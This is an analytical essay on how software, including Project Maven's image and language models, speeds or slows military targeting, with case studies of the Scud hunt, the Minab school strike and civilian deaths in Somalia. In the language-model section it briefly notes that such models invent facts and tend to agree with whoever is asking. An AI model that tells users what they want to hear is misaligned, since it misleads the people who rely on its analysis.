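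A ranked list of tasks works well enough until a new target turns up and someone has to take a sensor off another task. A drone sent 100 miles to look at a possible launcher leaves its old task uncovered until it returns. The list shows which task ranks higher, but not by how much. Rhodes, Hagen and Westergren (2007) found in *New Tools Can Make Intelligence Collection More Responsive to Time-Sensitive Targets* that intelligence officers might therefore not know the relative importance of the tasks they were trading off.

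Their proposal, which RAND published in April 2007, was to do most of this thinking in advance. Planners would write down how each task serves the commander's aims. For example, watching a suspected storage site serves the aim of monitoring weapons of mass destruction. They would also score each task's importance and estimate the chance that a sensor would succeed, given the weather and the enemy's efforts to hide. Officers could then assign and reassign sensors by expected utility, which in the simplest case is importance multiplied by the chance of success.

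Some invented numbers show why this can change the decision. A drone is watching a suspected chemical store, a task worth 6 points with a 90 percent chance of success, so its expected value is 5.4. A report comes in of a launcher 100 miles away. Finding it is worth 10 points, and on a simple priority list it would win. But the drone needs an hour to get there, and if the chance that the launcher will still be in sight is only 20 percent, the expected value is 2, so the drone should stay. If the launcher were ten miles away and the chance were 70 percent, the value would be 7 and the diversion would be worth making. (A full calculation would also count what the drone misses on the way.)

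A computer could compare every sensor in the region far faster than an officer could. Getting commanders to agree on how to score them is harder. An army commander who wants to know what is behind the next hill will value a drone differently from an air commander who is hunting launchers. An algorithm can retask sensors quickly, but it will apply whatever values the commanders agreed on. It is better for them to settle those values before a launcher appears.

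### What software can speed up

Automatic cueing, which uses one sensor's detection to point another, is probably the most useful contribution. Danskine (2001), in *Time-Sensitive Targeting Model*, explains that detection needs a wide field of view, while the sensors that can identify a target often see only a small area. In 2001, people combined the sensors' reports by voice or over data links. Software can match a radar contact with an intercepted signal and immediately pass the location to a drone's camera. The SRA simulation predicted large but very variable time savings from this kind of cueing.

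Cueing also creates demand for the scarcer sensors needed for a closer look. Radar can detect moving vehicles over a huge area, but Marzolf notes that in Kosovo in 1999, operators of the Joint STARS radar aircraft could not tell a tank from a tractor pulling refugees. If radar detects a hundred moving vehicles, all of them may need a closer look, and ten drones can't inspect them all quickly. Image recognition helps if it can rule out the tractors using pictures the force already has. If those pictures are too coarse to distinguish tractors from tanks, the force still has to send a drone.

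The most direct way for AI to reduce travel time is to search old data for patterns and predict where launchers are likely to appear, so that a drone is already waiting there. In 2004 Marzolf proposed putting small loitering weapons over the places where analysts expected the enemy to move, though he conceded that earlier intelligence had not been good enough to make this worthwhile. But in 1991 planning was missing as well as prediction. According to secretaryrofdefenserock, US intelligence had told commanders before the war about Iraq's surveyed launch points in the western desert, and had reported that crews moved mainly at night to fire around sunset or sunrise. The senior commanders thought the Scuds militarily unimportant and made no plan to hunt the mobile launchers.

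Software cannot add aircraft to the fleet, and enemy attacks can shrink it. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Iran struck radar systems and "mission-critical aircraft" at US bases in five countries during the 2026 war. Software also cannot recover information that a sensor never received. Some radars can penetrate leaves but not tree trunks, and none of the sensors Marzolf reviews can reliably find a vehicle that is hidden, parked and silent.

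### Iran's launchers in 2026

The same problem arose again in the war with Iran, this time with Maven in use. In early May, *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran Can Outlast Trump’s Hormuz Blockade for Months* (Strobel, Hudson and Nakashima, 2026) cited a US official as saying that Iran still had about 75 percent of its prewar mobile launchers. Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites* relays a later New York Times report that puts the share at about 70 percent. President Trump had said that only 18 or 19 percent of Iran's missiles remained.

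These figures fit the history of the Scud hunt, but they don't prove that finding launchers was the problem. Many of Iran's missiles were in underground sites whose locations US forces may have known, and there the difficulty was destroying or sealing the tunnels. It is also unclear how much effort went into hunting launchers. secretaryrofdefenserock allows that the United States and Israel may have used relatively few weapons on them, but also argues that there were far too few Reapers to watch more than a fraction of the country. US forces did mine roads leading out of suspected missile bases, which makes sense if following each launcher is too hard, because a mine can hit a truck that no drone is tracking.

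Getting a sensor into place is the limiting step when a target stays visible for less time than a suitable sensor needs to reach it. A launcher that is in the open for half an hour will escape a drone that is an hour away, even if every later step is instantaneous. A target that none of the force's sensors can detect will also escape. For the fixed sites hit in much of the opening day's strikes on Iran, or for a vehicle that a drone is already following, sensors have collected the data, and the delay comes from what people and software do with it.

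## Reading the data and passing it on

Even when a sensor is already watching a launcher, people have to work out what the picture or intercepted signal shows and get the result to those who choose and fire the weapon. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) distinguishes NGA Maven, a set of image-analysis tools run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), from Palantir's Maven Smart System platform. NGA Maven mainly speeds up reading the data, while the Maven Smart System mainly speeds up passing on the results. Officials often credit "Maven" with both improvements, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from AI and how much from connecting computers that did not previously exchange data.

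### More pictures than people can look at

The Pentagon started Project Maven because it was filming far more video than it could watch. CSIS reports that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones collected footage around the clock that nobody reviewed. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Katrina Manson describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot.

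The military has not published the size of this backlog, so CSIS offers a commercial comparison. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imaging company, told the think tank that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of imagery from Maxar's satellites. Keeping up would therefore take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365). The estimate measures workload, and it comes from a company that has also worked on Maven. It assumes that somebody wants to examine every picture, even those of empty desert.

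A backlog doesn't delay every target. If a drone crew is already watching the launcher, people can read the video within seconds without AI. The software matters more when the launcher appears in a satellite picture that nobody would have opened. Automated reading therefore helps most in the find step, where it can reveal a target that the force would otherwise have missed.

NGA's director told Congress that the volume of data her agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (Bredenkamp, *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, 2026). Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front every month, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

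### How a model flags an object

Engineers train an image-recognition model on many pictures in which people have marked and labelled the objects. When the trained model processes a new picture, a step called "inference", it draws boxes around areas that resemble those examples and gives each box a label and a confidence score. An analyst then accepts or rejects these boxes, called "detections". Users can set the minimum score a box needs to appear on the screen. A lower minimum finds more real objects, such as launchers, but also produces more false alarms.

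False alarms are a serious problem because the objects are so small. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, Bredenkamp's predecessor, compared the task with face recognition at an airport. A traveller's face fills about 80 percent of the camera's view. The objects his agency looks for fill about 0.02 percent of a picture taken from space, and their owners are trying to hide them. A picture divided into patches of that size would have 5,000 of them, so a model that wrongly flags one patch in 1,000 would produce an average of five false alarms per picture, and most pictures contain no launcher.

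A model can be worse than the analysts and still help them a great deal. Suppose that 20,000 pictures arrive in a day, 100 of them show a launcher, and analysts have time to open 1,000. If they choose at random, they open about five pictures with a launcher, and if they recognise 84 percent of launchers, they find about four. If a model chooses the 1,000 pictures instead and catches only 60 percent of the launchers, the analysts open 60 pictures with a launcher and find about 50, roughly twelve times as many.

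The example overstates the model's advantage because real analysts don't choose pictures at random. They know which roads and bases to watch. The model also has to be very selective, wrongly flagging only about one patch in 100,000, to keep the list down to 1,000 pictures. The analysts never see 40 launchers because the model didn't flag them.

The reported gain in NGA's daily work was much smaller. Whitworth said computer vision had let analysts sort through 40 percent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. This figure measures throughput in routine work rather than in an exercise. Data that triples over six years grows by about 20 percent a year, so a single 40 percent gain would let the agency keep up with the growth for about two years.

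Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, also reported that the models' latency, meaning the time lag in running inference, had improved by 80 percent in a year. For example, a model that used to take ten minutes to process a batch of pictures would now take two, but the analyst would need as long as before to check the boxes the model drew. He gave no starting time, so the number of minutes saved is unknown.

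A shortage of computing power can also slow the work. According to ExecutiveGov (2025), Whitworth said in August 2024 that Maven had started to slow down because it had more users but only its 2017 level of computing power. He later said that the agency had acquired enough to meet demand.

### How often the models are right

The most widely repeated accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report by Manson. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Air Force Times, which attributes the figures to Pentagon data, adds that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

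Neither article explains what counted as a correct identification. A model can miss a launcher that is there or flag one that isn't, and a single percentage doesn't show which mistake is more common. Misses can delay the force more than false alarms do. An analyst spends a few seconds checking a false alarm, but a missed launcher never appears on the screen, and the force may need hours to find it another way. Even a correct label is not enough for the positive identification that a strike requires.

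Manson's 2024 report is also the source of a much-quoted speed comparison. A member of the corps told her that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it, which cuts his time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. These figures are one person's estimate of his own throughput, and nobody has published a timed trial to go with them. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's 2026 review of Manson's book, quotes an officer's account of agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Some of the 75 seconds saved were probably once spent fetching evidence that the software now puts on the screen, but some may have been spent looking at that evidence.

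Accuracy also depends heavily on where the force is fighting. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, and its success rate drops elsewhere. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models had not been adapted to snow or to the tanks they had to detect. In Bateman and Manson, Manson describes how American staff gathered more satellite pictures and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on images of the armoured column heading for Kyiv. Such retraining is fast for military procurement, but it cannot start until the force has pictures of the new enemy in the new landscape.

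Maven's first deployment, in Somalia in 2017, shows that a poor model can waste time but occasionally be valuable. Kraus recounts that special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. After a contractor worked with the operators, more than half of the software's detections were still wrong, but it helped them detect people and vehicles. During one raid, it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed.

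A model's confidence scores can be misleading, so using them to decide which detections need less checking is a risky way to save time. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting model, separate from Maven, was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. Air Force Times quotes Major General Daniel Simpson as saying, "It was confidently wrong." He blamed the training data. Staff who checked detections less because of those scores would have accepted mostly mistakes.

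Public sources from 2025 and 2026 contain claims of improvement but hardly any numbers. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", without giving scores or test conditions. In May 2025 Whitworth announced that the agency had accredited two models, one of them used by NGA Maven, under a pilot scheme that checks models against its standards. He did not publish their results. In 2026 Air Force Times was still quoting the 60 and 84 percent figures from two years earlier.

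The models have probably improved a good deal since then, because image recognition in general has and the agency's analysts have spent years correcting them. But nobody outside can check whether they now match people at spotting camouflaged vehicles in an unfamiliar country. Results from drones that have to recognise targets for themselves suggest caution, though that is a harder task than helping an analyst. In Bateman and Manson, Manson says that Maven algorithms adapted for such drones could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

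### Moving results between systems

Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, thinks reading the data was the smaller problem. In a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes, he said that before these technologies his colleagues spent "like 3 percent" of their time analysing data and the other 97 percent gathering it.

If Cukor is roughly right, image recognition alone could not have helped much. Making the analysis instantaneous would have saved only 3 percent of the analysts' time. Making the gathering ten times faster would have sped up their whole job by a factor of 1/(0.03 + 0.097), or nearly eight, by the formula for one faster step. But his figure is a recollection, and he has an obvious interest in making the old way look bad. It also describes how analysts spent their working day, not how long a particular target waited. An analyst may spend a week assembling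 files on a region and then recognise a launcher in a minute.

Gathering the data took so long because many sensors and computers used their manufacturers' own data formats. Analysts sometimes had to consult printouts from terminals in different places, CSIS reports, and staff transferred detections by hand between the eight or nine systems that Maven replaced. If retyping and checking take three minutes per handoff, the eight handoffs between nine systems add 24 minutes. If each handoff also carries a 1 percent chance of a typing mistake, about 8 percent of targets arrive with an error. A shared database removes most of the delay and errors, even without AI.

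Even a simple data link can save minutes, as two training flights shortly after the 1999 Kosovo war showed. Major General Daniel Leaf, who took part in both, later described them to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On one, a controller directed British Harrier pilots by voice from landmark to landmark, and they needed about ten minutes just to find the target. On the other, a rudimentary data link gave American F-16 pilots the target's heading, distance, elevation, description and location, and they found and attacked it in less than a minute.

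Leaf's figures measure how long a single handoff took, from the controller to the pilot. They come from two flights with different aircraft, so the tenfold gain is only a rough guide. The handoff was faster because the F-16 pilots received the location as data and did not have to work it out from a conversation. The Air Force was also already trying to merge its intelligence on one screen. In 2002 it tested ISR manager, a web-based program that combined information from radar aircraft, drones and other sensors, but officials concluded that it needed more work before field use.

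Staff can also complete forms and requests faster. Whitworth reported that in exercises in 2024, a simplified interface cut the time needed to create a request for satellite imagery from 60 minutes to five. This saves staff time and may prevent a missed satellite pass, but the satellite still has to pass over the area before it can take the image.

Many systems remain unconnected. During an exercise in 2024, an Army aviation battalion found that its flight-planning software did not communicate with Maven. The soldiers worked on the problem for several months with specialists from their division and Palantir, according to the U.S. Army's *TF Cardinal Innovates with Maven*. The best solution at the time was to send the routes through another airspace system, which published them in an order that Maven could read. The separate spreadsheets that delay air planning are part of the same problem,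 which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found in ammunition supply.

### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The best-known measurements of Maven's speed come from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System from late 2020. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the exercises. Soldiers, programmers and testers practised finding possible targets, locating them, filtering out those they could not lawfully attack, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. They started with basic simulations and worked up to live fire at practice targets. The developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so soldiers could quickly find out whether a change had helped. For example, when soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, they told the developers,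 who improved it.

For the first exercise, the corps put an inflatable tank in the open at its base in North Carolina. An algorithm identified it in commercial satellite imagery, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit, which struck the tank. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour* reports that Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commanding general, told a conference in August 2024 that this "digital target pass" had taken 743 minutes, more than 12 hours. He said it could now be done in under a minute.

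Cogbill's figures measure the latency of one handoff. The drop from 743 minutes to one compares an early prototype with a mature version of the same tool, so 743 minutes is not a measure of the normal time before Maven. In 1991, British teams hunting Scuds could sometimes get bombs onto a target in about 50 minutes. A fair comparison would be with a practised staff using ordinary radios and data links, but the corps has not published one. Under a minute would still be very good if it covers the whole handoff from the confirmed detection to the firing unit, but Cogbill does not make clear whether it does.

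Probasco reports that about 20 people matched the output of the 2003 Iraq cell, which had more than 2,000. She based her study on interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and on watching a development exercise. If the comparison is sound, output per person rose about a hundredfold.

The comparison is very uncertain. Probasco deliberately left out the system's operational details, so readers cannot tell whether "performance" means targets per day, minutes per target or something else. The 2003 cell worked on a real war across a whole country, and its 2,000 staff may include people in roles that were not counted for the exercise. The result has since become better known than the evidence justifies. Whitworth said in 2025 that the team had matched "and even" exceeded the older cell, and CSIS and CSET both repeat the comparison, but their accounts trace back to Probasco's study and do not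 independently confirm it.

Army leaders want the corps's units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and the ones they dismiss. For a cell of 20, that would mean 50 decisions per person per hour, or one every 72 seconds. The man who told Manson he signed off on 80 an hour was already working faster. No published exercise has shown whether a unit can sustain the pace for a day, on real targets and with enough evidence for each.

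Whitworth's own claim covers more of the chain. In his 2025 speech, he said that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes during a recent exercise. He did not name the unit or the exercise, or give exact times. The claim is plausible if firing units were already in range, because most of the delay would then have come from passing information along.

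All these exercises differ from combat in ways that favour the software. An inflatable tank in a field does not move or hide, and no civilians live nearby. A real enemy may also jam the links that carry the data.

By May 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps was regularly using Maven to pass possible targets to Ukrainian forces. It called these "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. Kraus reports that the corps passed on 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. That is about 11 an hour around the clock, far below 1,000, although the count leaves out everything the staff looked at and dismissed. In Bateman and Manson, Manson says that sometimes only seconds passed between the Americans finding something and the Ukrainians acting on it. She does not say how often this happened, but it suggests that the handoff can be that fast in an actual war, at least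 when Ukrainian artillery is loaded and waiting.

### What language models add

Maven's language models speed up the work that leads to a decision, while its image models find targets in pictures, Manson explains in Bateman and Manson. Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at NGA until 2025, told her that the language models can process thousands of detections and identify patterns over time, according to CSIS. For example, if an image model had drawn a box around a truck near the same tunnel on six different nights, a language model could combine those six boxes with an intercepted message and flag for an analyst that the tunnel is probably in use. People can do this too, but they first have to notice that the six boxes are related.

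AI also helps to pass information on. An American officer often can't forward a classified picture to an ally until somebody has checked the disclosure rules, which is notoriously slow. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes a portal that tracks disclosure requests, sends out material that allies may see, and includes a rules library that runs on a language model. In a coalition war, this portal could save more time than a faster image model. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published how long a request now takes.

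The speed claims for language models are weaker than those for the rest of Maven. The official who told Manson of a fivefold gain, which may only refer to targets per day, said it came on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, the two gains would make targeting 50 times faster, but only if both figures measure the same thing. GZERO Media, also drawing on Manson, says AI helps in the find and fix steps, before anyone authorises a strike.

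The nearest measured result for automated text processing comes from NGA's work on safety at sea, where staff turn incoming reports into warnings for ships. Whitworth said that an automated system there had cut processing time by about 65 percent and data-entry errors by 35 percent. Those are useful gains, and officials rarely report errors alongside speed. But warnings to shipping arrive in fairly standard forms, and nobody writes them to deceive the reader, as an enemy may do with a radio message.

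NGA is also testing models that handle both images and text, which could let analysts ask about an image in ordinary language. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that at least three such tests were under way and that they showed promise for faster and more complete identification. In ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, his deputy, Brett Markham, described the goal as getting information to analysts in minutes instead of hours.

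How much time a language model saves depends on how carefully people check its output. In Bateman and Manson, Manson lists familiar faults, including invented facts and a tendency to agree with whoever is asking. An analyst can easily spot a wrong box on a picture by looking at the picture, but catching a wrong sentence in a summary of 200 reports is harder because the analyst has to open the reports. If the model writes the summary in ten seconds and an analyst needs 40 minutes to check the passages it relies on, the step still takes about 40 minutes.

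## Confirming what the target is

An analyst who accepts a model's "truck" label confirms that the image shows a truck. To attack it, a force also needs positive identification (PID), for which US texts set the standard of "reasonable certainty". Under the rules-of-engagement card that American ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003, soldiers needed reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target, and had to ask the next commander up if they lacked it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction on collateral damage uses the same phrase, but defines the target by its function as well as its location. A staff can therefore have a building's exact coordinates and still misidentify it if its use has changed.

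Neither text defines reasonable certainty as a percentage, so commanders have to judge how much evidence is enough. Some operations have had a stricter standard. Under President Obama, strikes outside what the government called "areas of active hostilities" required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed.

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. If they doubt whether a school is in military use, they must presume that it isn't. Human Rights Watch (2026) says US forces have a related duty to take all feasible precautions against civilian harm. Whether a check is feasible depends partly on time. A half-hour check may be impossible for a launcher that is about to fire, but it is easy for a building that will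 still be there next week. When software makes a check quick, it is harder for a commander to argue that there was no time for it.

### Detection, classification and identification

Detection means noticing that something is there, and classification puts it in a category, such as a truck or a missile launcher. Image models do both. Positive identification (PID) also requires evidence about whose launcher it is and whether the force may lawfully attack it, which the image often doesn't contain.

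A model's confidence score applies only to its label, not to whether the object is a lawful target. This is true even of a perfectly calibrated model, one that is right 90 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence. For example, if a model labels a structure "building" with 99 percent confidence, the label would be correct whether the structure is a barracks or a former barracks that is now a school.

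An attack in Syria shows how much can depend on the difference between detecting an object and confirming what it is. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the October 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, later said that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether anyone had good grounds for treating it as hostile.

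Analysts usually want more than one source before they identify a target, and a little probability theory explains why. Let *r* be the number of times more often a piece of evidence turns up with launchers than with other trucks. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before it × *r*

Suppose an area has one launcher for every 100 other trucks, and a model flags 80 percent of launchers but also 4 percent of other trucks. Then *r* is 20, and the odds that a flagged truck is a launcher are 20 to 100, or about 17 percent. Suppose analysts also pick up a certain radio signal near 60 percent of launchers and only 1 percent of other trucks, so *r* for the signal is 60. If they pick up that signal near a flagged truck, the odds that it is a launcher rise to 12 to 1, or about 92 percent.

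The second multiplication is valid only if the two sources err independently. If the second source is another report based on the same picture, *r* is close to 1 and the probability stays near 17 percent, however many reports repeat it. A system that gathers everything about a target on one screen can make it easier to count the same evidence twice, unless it also shows where each report came from.

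### Which checks have to wait for new evidence

Finding a second source can be one of the fastest checks or one of the slowest. If an archive already contains an intercepted message that confirms the target, a language model may find it in seconds. If not, analysts have to wait for the launcher's crew to transmit, and a careful crew may stay silent.

Confirming a target by watching how people behave takes as long as the behaviour itself. Seeing a crew raise a missile largely confirms that the vehicle is a launcher, but a commander who waits for this may have only minutes left to stop the launch. Analysts may need to watch a building for several days to learn who uses it. For example, a picture of an Iranian school taken on a Friday, when schools there are closed, would show an empty playground. Software can search old video for earlier visits by the same vehicle, but only if a sensor was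 recording at the time.

Checking a target against the no-strike list should take a computer almost no time, but the check will miss a school that nobody has entered. Keeping the list accurate takes longer, because somebody has to find each hospital and school, add it, and notice when one opens or moves. A former Pentagon official told TribLIVE that colleagues knew the list was out of date when he worked there, and that work on updating it stopped after Secretary of War Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible.

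Old data creates a similar problem, and its size is easy to underestimate. If a share *c* of sites changes use each year, the share of records that are still correct after *a* years is

(1 − *c*)^*a*

If only one site in a thousand changed use each year, about 1 percent of the records in a ten-year-old list would be wrong. A force that struck 1,000 sites from that list without checking them would hit about ten that had changed use. The rate is invented, but the example shows how a database can be 99 percent accurate and still lead to several disastrous strikes in a day.

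A computer can flag every old record at once. It can also compare old and new satellite pictures of each site and mark the sites with a new wall, road or playground so an analyst can examine them. If no recent picture exists, the staff must wait for a satellite or aircraft to take one.

Software saves the most time when the evidence already exists but nobody has put it together. This is usually true of a fixed site that satellites have photographed for years, but often not of a launcher that has just left the trees.

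### The strike on the school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. AP (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. According to Just Security, a journal of national security law, three missiles hit the compound in rapid succession while 170 to 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

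The death toll is still uncertain. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165, and Iranian officials told Reuters 175. The highest detailed count comes from Iranian state media, which reported 182 deaths (168 children and 14 teachers), according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Some lower figures in the press, such as The Decoder's estimate of 120, count only children.

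The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of the base. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which retells a CNN report. A picture from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, shows dozens of children playing in the yard.

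The school was not hard to find by other means either. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found dozens of online photographs of the pupils and their activities. Bright murals covered the wall between the school and the base. At least six other buildings in the military compound were hit, and the school was the northernmost building struck.

The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least one American analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, almost seven years before the strike. But the note was in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official targeting database, so it never reached the commanders who approved the target.

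According to Harici, official targeting data still depended on MIDB, a database from the 1980s that relies on people entering data by hand. The Pentagon was replacing it with MARS, which uses AI, but the move was years behind schedule. Before the war, analysts had to update thousands of targets in a short time. They started with moving targets and sites that posed an immediate threat to US forces, and left fixed sites for later. When the war began, the record for the base beside the school was more than ten years old.

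According to Cohen and colleagues' sources, Central Command then used outdated information to create the coordinates for the strike. The Washington Post (2026) and Ali and Stewart, reporting for Reuters, heard much the same from their sources in March. The agreement is reassuring, but all three reports relied on anonymous people familiar with the matter or with an unfinished inquiry, and some of them may have been the same people.

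Both databases had displayed warnings that the information needed updating, and a target could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. In July, Cohen reported the most serious allegation in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes anyway. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

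The reports also point to a lack of staff. Harici says that earlier cuts had reduced Central Command's team of civilian-harm specialists from ten people to one full-time employee. Captain Tim Hawkins, the command's spokesman, denied to TribLIVE that only one person was assigned to the work, but would not give a number. Such teams help maintain no-strike lists and check targets, so a larger one might have identified the school if someone had asked it to examine this target. The reports don't establish whether anyone asked the team to do so.

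The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry on 23 October, according to EconoTimes. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted a version in April, according to lawmakers whom Cohen cites. In May the command's chief, Admiral Cooper, said that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July an official told Cohen that the report was delayed for further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. President Trump has said that he doesn't think "there can be a conclusive report".

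### Haste or a bad database

One reading of the Minab strike is that the rush to prepare targets removed a check. Thousands of targets needed updating, the war was about to start, and commanders overrode warnings to get their list ready. In this reading, AI is part of the problem because it encourages a force to process more targets than its staff can verify. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed, and that the people behind them may not have been able to keep up.

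The rival explanation is that the database would have failed at any speed. The record had been wrong for about a decade, almost all of it before the rush. The New York Times (2026) reports that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. A former senior defence official explains in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialists designate a target years in advance, with layers of oversight, but that nobody necessarily reviews it again until commanders consider a strike. Extra time would also not have connected the analyst's 2019 note to the official database.

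Albergotti takes this second view and blames people, not AI. He writes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared current satellite photographs with older ones. Analysts can do this, but his sources did not know whether anyone had requested a comparison for Minab.

The July allegation weakens the claim that the strike would have happened even if the commanders had worked more slowly. If the databases flagged the record as out of date, the commanders had a reason to doubt it, and comparing two satellite pictures would probably have revealed the fence and the separate entrance. Haste does not explain why the record was ten years old, so the most plausible account is that years of neglect created the error and the rush removed the last good chance to catch it.

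The rush that Cohen's sources describe came from commanders who wanted targets ready for the start of the war. No source shows that they skipped the check because software worked faster than they could. AI may still have contributed in a smaller way, because a tool that lets planners line up thousands of targets also creates thousands of records to verify.

Checking the sites need not have been an enormous job. If an analyst takes half an hour to compare old and new pictures of a site, 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or one working week for about 13 people. The half hour is a guess, and the analysts had other work. But the planning for the opening attack had lasted months, so the United States could probably have taken a recent look at each fixed site and still hit 1,000 targets on the first day.

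It is less clear how the school got onto the list. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. The New York Times wrote in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. At the time, officials thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology. These accounts are compatible if Maven drew on the official database, which still described the school as part of a naval base. In that case, an old human error would have appeared as a new recommendation from Maven.

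The Pentagon could settle much of the dispute with records it already holds. The most useful would show when anyone last opened the file on the Minab site, which warnings appeared on the screen, who overrode them and how long the decision took. It would also help to know how many other targets had the same warning, and whether commanders routinely overrode such warnings in earlier, slower campaigns. If they did, the pressure of the opening days would explain much less.

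A rerun of the review would be even better evidence. Analysts who have never heard of Minab could receive the original file, mixed in with others, and review it with the usual tools and no deadline. The database explanation would be right if most of them approved the school as a naval building, while haste would be the better explanation if most asked for a recent picture and rejected the target. A second group could do the same under the time limits of late February, to measure how many more mistakes people make in a hurry.

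Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now makes more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This is sensible if the AI is used to compare pictures and search for public information about each site, because at Minab the evidence already existed. It would help little if commanders could still override the result, or if the software checked the old record only against documents copied from it.

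### Civilian deaths after Maven reached Somalia

One strike cannot show whether AI makes mistaken identifications more or less common overall. In November 2026 the Intercept and Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, published a study of many strikes, comparing the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia with the two years after. The system reached Baledogle, a base where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017 (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results, from which deaths per 100 strikes can be calculated.

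| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. Deaths per strike are a better indication of whether US forces were identifying targets correctly, but still an imperfect one, since civilians may be standing next to a correctly identified target.

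The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could also be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap this large would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the risk per strike had not changed.

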